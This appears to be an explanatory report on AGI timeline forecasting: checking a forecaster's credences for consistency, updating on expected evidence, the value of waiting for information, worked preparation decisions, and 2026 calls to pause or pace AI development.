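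A forecaster can ask what her later self will know that she doesn't. A nervous flyer learns nothing about aircraft safety by sitting down in the plane, but a forecaster who uses a new model for a week learns where it fails and how much help it needs. If her forecast already assumed the model's abilities, she should update only on what she learns beyond them.

A late reaction is also different from a response to a real surprise. When Cotra and Greenblatt moved their forecasts in early 2026, the models had beaten expectations that the two had written down or could state. Someone who had predicted those models' performance correctly and still moved their forecast as far would have been reacting late, which was Carlsmith's mistake.

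### A consistency check for a timeline

A forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance. She also gives a 70% chance to AI models completing month-long projects next year. If they do, she would say 35%, and otherwise 10%. Her expected credence is

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 10% = 24.5% + 3% = 27.5%

This is 7.5 points above her stated 20%, so at least one of her four numbers must change. The table shows what happens if she changes only one.

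| Number | Now | Value that would restore consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Present credence in AGI by 2032 | 20% | 27.5% |
| Chance of month-long projects next year | 70% | 40% |
| Credence if models complete them | 35% | About 24% |
| Credence if they don't | 10% | None (it would have to be −15%) |

She can't make her estimates of 20%, 70% and 35% consistent by becoming more pessimistic about the futures in which models fail. At 20%, only 20 of 100 equally likely futures contain AGI by 2032. Even if models completed month-long projects next year in all 20, those would be 20 of the 70 futures with such projects, or about 29%, which is still below 35%.

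Anyone waiting for a particular signal can use the same reasoning to quickly check their current credence, which must be at least the chance of the signal multiplied by the credence they would have after it. Carlsmith applies this to people who dismiss AI risk until it gets conventional academic approval, such as a paper in *Nature*. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise their credence in AI risk above 1%, that credence should already be above 0.1%.

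To decide which number is wrong, the forecaster should look for the one she has the least evidence for. The 70% is the easiest to check. If the best models can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, a month-long project of about 160 working hours is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. That would take about 13 months at four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026, and 23 months at the long-run rate of seven months per doubling. If she has no reason to expect faster progress, her chance for next year should be below 50%. Lowering it to 45% would reduce her expected credence to about 21%, which removes most of the conflict.

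The 20% may be a number she has repeated since before she thought about month-long projects. If she can defend the other three numbers but can't say where the 20% came from, she should move to 27.5% now. If she built the 20% carefully from many kinds of evidence and made up the other three for this exercise, she should trust it more than she trusts them.

Her imagined 35% could also be wrong. She can test it by asking how likely models would be to complete month-long projects in futures with and without AGI by 2032. With the other numbers as stated, her answers imply that models complete them in 89% of the futures with AGI by 2032 and in 63% of the rest. If she thinks the projects would be almost as common without AGI by 2032, because they are easy to check and need few new ideas, then she has planned too large an update. People have often expected feats such as winning at chess to mean more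 than they did.

The imagined reaction may instead be too small. She might remember that she felt far more convinced by the last two models than she had expected to, and that the reasons still seemed good months later. If she would really go to 50%, and trusts that reaction, her expected credence is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

and her stated 20% is even further off than it first seemed. If she thinks the convincing feeling usually fades, she should subtract the part that fades, as Briggs recommends.

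She can spread the correction across several numbers. For example, a 24% credence now, a 60% chance of month-long projects, and a 33% credence if they happen are consistent to within rounding. Adjusting each number a little makes sense if she doubts all of them, but not if she only wants to avoid finding out which one is wrong.

### Arguments and hypotheses not yet considered

The check can reveal a conflict among stated numbers, but a forecaster may also change her mind because she thinks of something new. Bayes' rule assumes that she already knows everything that follows from her evidence, which nobody does. In the week before he published his forecast, Greenblatt moved his date later just by thinking more. A forecaster usually can't tell which way further thought will move her forecast. If she can, perhaps because she half remembers a good argument she has been avoiding, she should work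 through the argument instead of guessing where it leads.

Grace suggested to Carlsmith another reason why credences change without news. People may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part comes to mind that day. A forecaster might then say 15% on Monday and 30% on Thursday without having learned anything in between. She could answer the question on several days and compare the average with her planned reactions.

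Missing hypotheses cause a harder problem. Suppose a forecaster has considered only two possibilities: current methods lead to AGI by 2030, or AGI needs a breakthrough that comes after 2045. She can use Bayes' rule to shift credence between the two, but not to a third she hasn't considered, such as AI speeding up its own research from a slow start. She could reserve 10% for "something else", but she would have trouble estimating how likely any piece of evidence is under that hypothesis. When she does think of the third possibility, her forecast may jump in a way she hadn't included when averaging over her possible future forecasts.

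Noor and Yang describe a 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva that allows for this. In the model, a person updates by Bayes' rule after events she had anticipated, but reconsiders her whole prior after a sufficiently unlikely one. The AI Futures Project was in that position in November 2026, after the speed-up that its model had given less than a 4% chance. It was reasonable for the group to rethink its model, and it could not have averaged over the result of that rethinking in advance.

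Sometimes a forecaster can know the direction of an update without knowing the details. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticized attempts to estimate the computing power AGI needs from the computing power of the brain. He argued that someone who knew how brains and AGI systems each use computation would see such large differences that the comparison would seem futile. Since almost any specific facts would have this effect, people should discount the comparison before learning them.

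This applies the same theorem as his 2007 essay, though the two may seem to contradict each other. If every fact a person might learn would lower her credence, her expected future credence is lower than her present one, and she should lower it now. The weather forecaster's 50% was wrong for the same reason. Similarly, someone planning a kitchen renovation can't say whether the plumber will be late or the tiles will be out of stock, but nearly any detail she learns about how such projects go would make her expect hers to take longer.

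The argument is easy to misuse, because the facts a person can imagine may all come from one side. Someone who thinks about what AI systems still can't do will expect every detail to push their AGI forecast later, and someone who thinks about recent demonstrations will expect the opposite. Even if almost any fact would move the forecast in one direction, that isn't enough to justify an update now if the rare exceptions would have a large effect. Before updating, a forecaster should try to describe a result that would push her the other way, then estimate how likely it is and how far it would move her forecast.

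### Extrapolating one's own past revisions

A forecaster who has moved to earlier dates several times may wonder whether to make the next expected move now. Briggs discusses a similar case, in which a scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery but knows that most scientists like her come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs accepts that the scientist should be less confident today, because she expects the doubts to be justified. A forecaster's record of justified revisions can likewise be evidence for moving to an earlier date now.

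A forecaster has the strongest case for a correction when she has measured her errors on resolved questions. Suppose she has forecast 30 benchmark scores and 24 were above her median. If she were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of 24 or more scores being above her median would be less than 1 in 1,000. The questions won't be fully independent, but she still has good reason to raise her next benchmark forecasts. How far she should change her AGI date depends on how much she based it on benchmark scores.

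A run of revisions in the same direction is weaker evidence of sluggish updating than a run of errors, since correct updating can also produce one. Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2035 has risen by about 5 points at each of the last three updates, and she thinks there is an even chance that she updates sluggishly. If she does, she expects her credence to rise another 4 points on average, and if she doesn't, she expects no change. She should therefore add 2 points now, rather than the 5 she would add by extrapolating from her past updates.

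A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in opinion at the end of 2024 would have done badly. Lifland's median had moved from 2038 to 2032 during that year, and another year at the same pace would have brought it to 2026. Instead, it moved to 2035. Early dates looked more plausible again by November 2026, but the forecaster would have had no way to tell when the trend was about to turn.

A forecaster can also keep correcting for a mistake she has already fixed. If Todd had fixed his mistakes by the end of 2025, as he says, adding a further allowance for them would have made his later forecasts too high. A forecaster should identify why she was wrong, fix that, and then check her next few forecasts before adding any further allowance.

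### Writing down updates in advance

A forecaster who writes down her planned reactions can later tell whether she is reacting to a surprise or reacting late to something she expected. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023), a forum post prompted by Carlsmith's essay, tries this for the following year or so. For each topic, the author gives an expectation, usually with a probability, and explains how a different result should change their views. They expected Google's Gemini model to perform about as well as GPT-4, within 10 percentage points averaged across many benchmarks. A much better Gemini would make them slightly more confident in short timelines, and a much worse one would move them slightly toward longer ones. If AI agents were still as poor at the end of 2024 as in 2023, that would also be a small reason to expect AGI later.

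Words such as "slightly" make it impossible to run the consistency check on these plans. Some of the plans also leave out the expected result. The author gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt a policy for scaling up their models responsibly by the end of 2024, and planned to become more worried about AI risk if they didn't. If failure would raise that worry by 7 points, success should lower it by 3:

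0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

Publishing the reasons also helped the author because a commenter challenged the assumption that lack of knowledge is what mainly prevents biological attacks, and the author became much less certain about it. But the author warned that the exercise could make it harder to update properly later, because unforeseen circumstances may change what an event means. A plan should therefore be a default that the forecaster can depart from if she explains what she failed to anticipate. If she keeps departing in the same direction, her plans are probably biased.

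Scheduled public updates address a different problem, which is that people choose when to reconsider. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts about once a quarter. *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) argues that this is too slow, noting that Anthropic announced its Mythos preview five days after the April update. The post also objects that about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month move came from one changed assumption, which he justified mainly by being impressed with Opus 4.6. It proposes that forecasters keep their distributions in a shared public record, under agreed definitions, and log every change with a reason, as programmers do with code.

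A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could post smaller changes whenever it liked, but was wary of the extra effort. Frequent logging could also make forecasters more likely to skip small declines, because they would log a change when a model impressed them but not after a quiet month. Also reviewing the whole forecast on fixed dates would catch those declines.

At each review, the forecaster could write down her current probability and the average probability she expects to give at the next review. The two should usually be equal. If she writes 20% and 25%, she should run the consistency check on the events she expects before the next review, and either update now or work out why she expects to overreact.

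## How should people act now on evidence they expect later?

People should act on the credences they hold now, but they should also consider whether to wait for better evidence. A forecaster whose credence is 20%, and will probably rise to 25% next year, should still plan on 20%, because a small chance of a large fall balances the likely rise. But if the evidence she expects could change what she does, she may gain by seeing it before she commits, as long as the delay doesn't do too much harm.

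### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent person can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. "Worse" here means a lower expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes similar earlier results in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

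The proof starts from conservation of expected evidence. Because today's credences are the average of the possible later ones, the expected utility of any act today is the average of what it would be after each possible result. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for all the results:

value of deciding now = the highest, over all acts, of the sum of P(result) × EU(act | result)

Someone who waits can choose the best act for each result separately:

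value of deciding later = the sum of P(result) × the highest EU(act | result)

The second figure can't be lower than the first. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes the first as the maximum of an average and the second as an average of maxima. They are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result. So evidence that would greatly change a forecaster's credence has no practical value to her if she would do the same thing whatever it showed.

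Hosiasson's paper describes a photographer who must decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. If he can check a free forecast before his train leaves, he should. If the last train leaves before the forecast comes out, Good's theorem doesn't apply, because he would miss the trip if he waited.

Schwarz's other conditions are that the person updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best act, and that getting the evidence doesn't change how good the acts are. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography shouldn't read a plot summary of the novel first, because it would spoil the suspense. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the usual view is that apparent exceptions like this involve a hidden downside to learning.

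Waiting for more evidence about AGI has clear drawbacks. Preparations such as training safety researchers or negotiating a treaty take years, and some options disappear while people wait. Much of the evidence also comes from building more capable AI, so collecting it can increase the danger that people are waiting to learn about. Carlsmith also fears that many people will react late, in which case they may not use the evidence well when it comes.

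When evidence takes time or money to collect, people should often collect less of it than they might expect. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, found in a simple model that it is best to collect only a little unless the harm from a wrong conclusion would be very large compared with the time or money spent on evidence. A mistake about AGI could be extremely harmful, which seems to favor collecting a lot. But if collecting evidence mainly takes time away from preparing, higher stakes also make that lost time more harmful.

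### A worked decision

Consider an invented forecaster who gives early AGI a 20% chance. Preparing now would cost her 1 unit and would avert a loss of 8 units if AGI does come early. The value of preparing now is

0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6

She could instead wait a year. There is a 25% chance that her credence will have risen to 60% by then, and a 75% chance that it will have fallen to about 6.7%. The probability-weighted average is 20%, which matches her current credence, so she is coherent. If her credence falls, she won't prepare, because even preparation that averted the full 8 units would save only about 0.53 units on average, less than the 1 unit it takes.

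If she could wait without losing anything, waiting would be worth

0.25 × (0.6 × 8 − 1) = 0.95

The evidence would then be worth 0.35 to her, the difference between 0.95 and 0.6. All of this value comes from the futures in which her credence falls and she skips preparations she probably doesn't need. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* explain that this kind of calculation shows how much a person should be willing to pay for evidence.

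Here, waiting a year shortens her lead time, so her preparations will probably be less complete and avert less harm. They will avert none if AGI arrives during that year, and she also has to allow for that possibility in her estimate.

| Loss averted by late preparation | Value of waiting | Value of preparing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (nothing lost by waiting) | 0.95 | 0.6 | Wait |
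| 6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | Wait |
| About 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Prepare now |

The chance that her credence will fall is the same in every row, so the likely direction of the update can't determine which choice is better. In the last row, she should start now even though there is a 75% chance that she will soon think the preparations unnecessary. If she does, that won't show she was wrong to start.

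Expecting to become more worried isn't enough reason to start now, either. Suppose her 20% had an 80% chance of rising to 25% and a 20% chance of falling to zero. If waiting cost nothing, it would be worth

0.8 × (0.25 × 8 − 1) = 0.8

which is still more than 0.6. This evidence is worth only 0.2 to her, though, so she can afford to lose less lead time. She should wait only if late preparation would avert more than 7 units.

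In the example, preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 8, so preparing now beats never preparing whenever early AGI is more than 12.5% likely. Someone who won't prepare until early AGI is more than 50% likely is using a threshold four times as high.

### Will there be a clear signal?

Anyone who waits has to recognize when to stop waiting. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that no event before AGI itself will show everyone that it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

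Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky, and that each one's calm reassured the others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people leave when they hear one. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody has to feel foolish for leaving.

He expects the evidence about AGI to stay ambiguous, like the smoke, because even people close to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first airplane, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People can also explain away any achievement by saying the task was easier than it looked, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they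 could see how to build it with their current tools, but by then there would be almost no time left.

A reader of the essay pointed out with the example of rolling a die that the lack of warning needn't involve a mistake, since the expected wait never gets shorter when the hazard rate is constant.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who want to prepare later should be able to say what they will do and when. If they can't, they are probably procrastinating. He suggests that they imagine everyone agreeing on the chance of AGI within some number of years and on the right response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date isn't stopping them.

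Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern about a danger usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly by speaking early. A summary posted under *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of her essay, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons as dangers that people came to take seriously without any single alarm.

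Another reader replied that this makes the problem worse, because if alarms are rare, people have no reliable way to coordinate before a disaster. The reader gave the response to COVID-19 as an example of how badly that can go. *Warning shots*, a later forum post, argues that institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances but stayed complacent until the Sputnik satellite was launched. Less than a year later, Congress put billions of dollars into education. That response came in time to matter, but a response to a shock from AI may come too late.

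Events in 2026 support parts of both views. METR's November estimate led several people to call for action within days, but Mowshowitz also found many skeptics, so this wasn't the shared alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come. Concern had been building for months before the estimate, as Grace would expect. Yudkowsky had also predicted that heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing the danger just before AGI. Instead, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down while his company was speeding up its own. Embarrassment can't explain that gap, but competition might, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

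Counting on other people to respond later is also risky. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 forum post, describes an earlier belief that an AI catastrophe was unlikely, partly because politicians and the public would crack down once the danger became real. The post reports that most of society was still not waking up after an AI incident that year, but it expresses continued hope that the incident would be the necessary jolt.

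### Deciding in advance what to do

A conditional plan names a future observation and the response to it. Such a plan can beat both preparing now and waiting if some cheap groundwork today would make later preparation much more effective. Take the last row of the table, where late preparation averts 5 and the forecaster should prepare now. Suppose that for 0.1 she could do groundwork, such as drafting contracts and training a few people, that would let late preparation avert 7. If she then prepares only when her credence rises to 60%, the plan is worth

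0.25 × (0.6 × 7 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.7

This is better than the 0.6 from preparing now and the 0.5 from waiting without a plan, but it assumes that she will follow the plan. If the chance of that is below 87.5%, she should prepare now instead.

Yudkowsky observed that in the early years of his research organization, now called MIRI, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He advises anyone who plans to work later on AI alignment (making AI do what people want) to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best approach they can, and then publish it. The approach may be poor, but the person will have practiced doing something other than postponing.

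The observation also has to be definite enough for people to agree that it has happened. Carlsmith and a colleague made a simple model of AI timelines that included a "wake-up", the point at which the world would start to take AI seriously. In 2023, he thought they would have said that the wake-up had arrived, although much more waking up was still to come. People who had planned to act at the wake-up could have disagreed about whether it had happened.

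Anthropic's safety policy has a more precise threshold. Cotra explains that the company crosses it by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a stock-market filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

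Including expectations in the trigger lets the company act before the acceleration shows up in its results. But outsiders will find it harder to check what a company expects than what it has measured. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its forecasts in advance, so that others can see whether they meet the threshold.

Groundwork can also give governments options they don't have now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they claimed that companies were close to fully automating such research and that this would pose serious risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the signatories included senior people from most of the major Western AI companies.

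The employees asked for tools that governments could use later. IFP recommends, for example, that countries with national AI institutes work together on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. An agreement to slow down would need such methods, and developing them takes time. A government could therefore have good reason to start now even if it thought there was only a 20% chance of needing them soon.

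### Early dates or the whole range?

Someone who plans to be ready for AGI by the median date has about a 50% chance of being too late. The five-year distribution at the start of this report has a median of 2040 but gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035, so even someone ready at the start of 2036 would face that 40% chance of being too late.

One response is to choose plans that do reasonably well across the whole range of possible AGI dates. Training researchers, founding organizations and building a new field can be worthwhile even for people who expect AGI soon, though this work can take five years or more to pay off. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and would make a five-year project useless, the project still keeps 80% of its expected value. If it would otherwise achieve three times as much as a quick project, it is worth about 2.4 times as much after allowing for that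 risk.

People who plan for later dates also have to allow for governments, leading companies and AI methods that may have changed by the mid-2030s. A proposal designed around today's officials might be useless by then, and one that is politically impossible today might have become popular. Organizations that can change direction and people with broad skills lose less from such changes.

The case for concentrating on early dates is that work may make more difference if AGI comes soon. Fewer people will have prepared by then, so each additional person matters more. Early AGI would also probably resemble today's systems more closely, which makes it easier to prepare for. Work aimed at early dates often remains useful if AGI comes late, but work that takes ten years to produce results doesn't help if AGI arrives in two.

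A planner should therefore multiply the probability of each range of dates by the difference her work would make in it. Suppose a year of work would do 6 units of good if AGI comes early and she has prepared for that, or 1 unit if it comes late and she has prepared for that instead. With a 20% chance of early AGI and ignoring any benefit the work would have in the other case, the two choices are worth

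0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

She should prepare for early AGI, although late AGI is four times as likely. With 3 units instead of 6, she should prepare for late AGI, so the choice depends on more than the probabilities.

This calculation applies to one additional person's work. As more people prepare for early AGI, they use up the best opportunities, and eventually the next person can do more good by preparing for later dates. A community should therefore usually prepare for both early and late dates, even if most of its members specialize in one. Concentrating on early dates also has disadvantages that appear only if AGI comes late. People may have spent their savings or abandoned useful training, and the public may stop listening to those who warned about a particular year.

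In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to do virtually all cognitive work would arrive before 2028. If that AI would make a project useless, a project that pays off at the start of 2028 would also have only a 35–65% chance of being in time, and longer projects would have a lower chance. Someone who accepts this forecast has much more reason to choose quick work than someone who sees a 20% chance of such AI arriving within five years.

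### Calls to pause or pace AI development

Before its November forecast, the AI Futures Project already wanted AI development to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group was proposing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group recommended slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. According to Semafor, the plan included a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China. Kokotajlo said the group didn't oppose growth, but that people would have to avoid the risks to benefit from it.

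The November forecast made this advice more urgent. Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to halt, or at least pace, work on the most advanced AI if a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. Ideally, they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to make such an AI safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

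Others made similar calls that month. Six days after METR published its estimate, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) that people needed to pull the emergency brakes almost immediately. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Pausing and pacing are different policies. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least without a way to turn it off. Most people who signed the July letter still wanted better AI for uses such as medicine but didn't want AI research to accelerate out of control.

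Either policy could give people more time to prepare. In the worked example, slower development might let preparations that start next year avert 7 units instead of 5, which could justify waiting for more evidence. But both policies would delay the benefits of AI, and a country that slowed down would need some assurance that its rivals were doing the same. A pause would also prevent researchers from learning from new models, although they could keep studying the existing ones.

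Forecasters still disagree about how likely very early AGI is. The case for pausing now depends heavily on that probability, but the case for building the ability to pause depends on it less, because preparing requires giving up much less than pausing does. Someone who thinks the November forecast is too early could reject an immediate pause and still want governments to start developing verification methods now.
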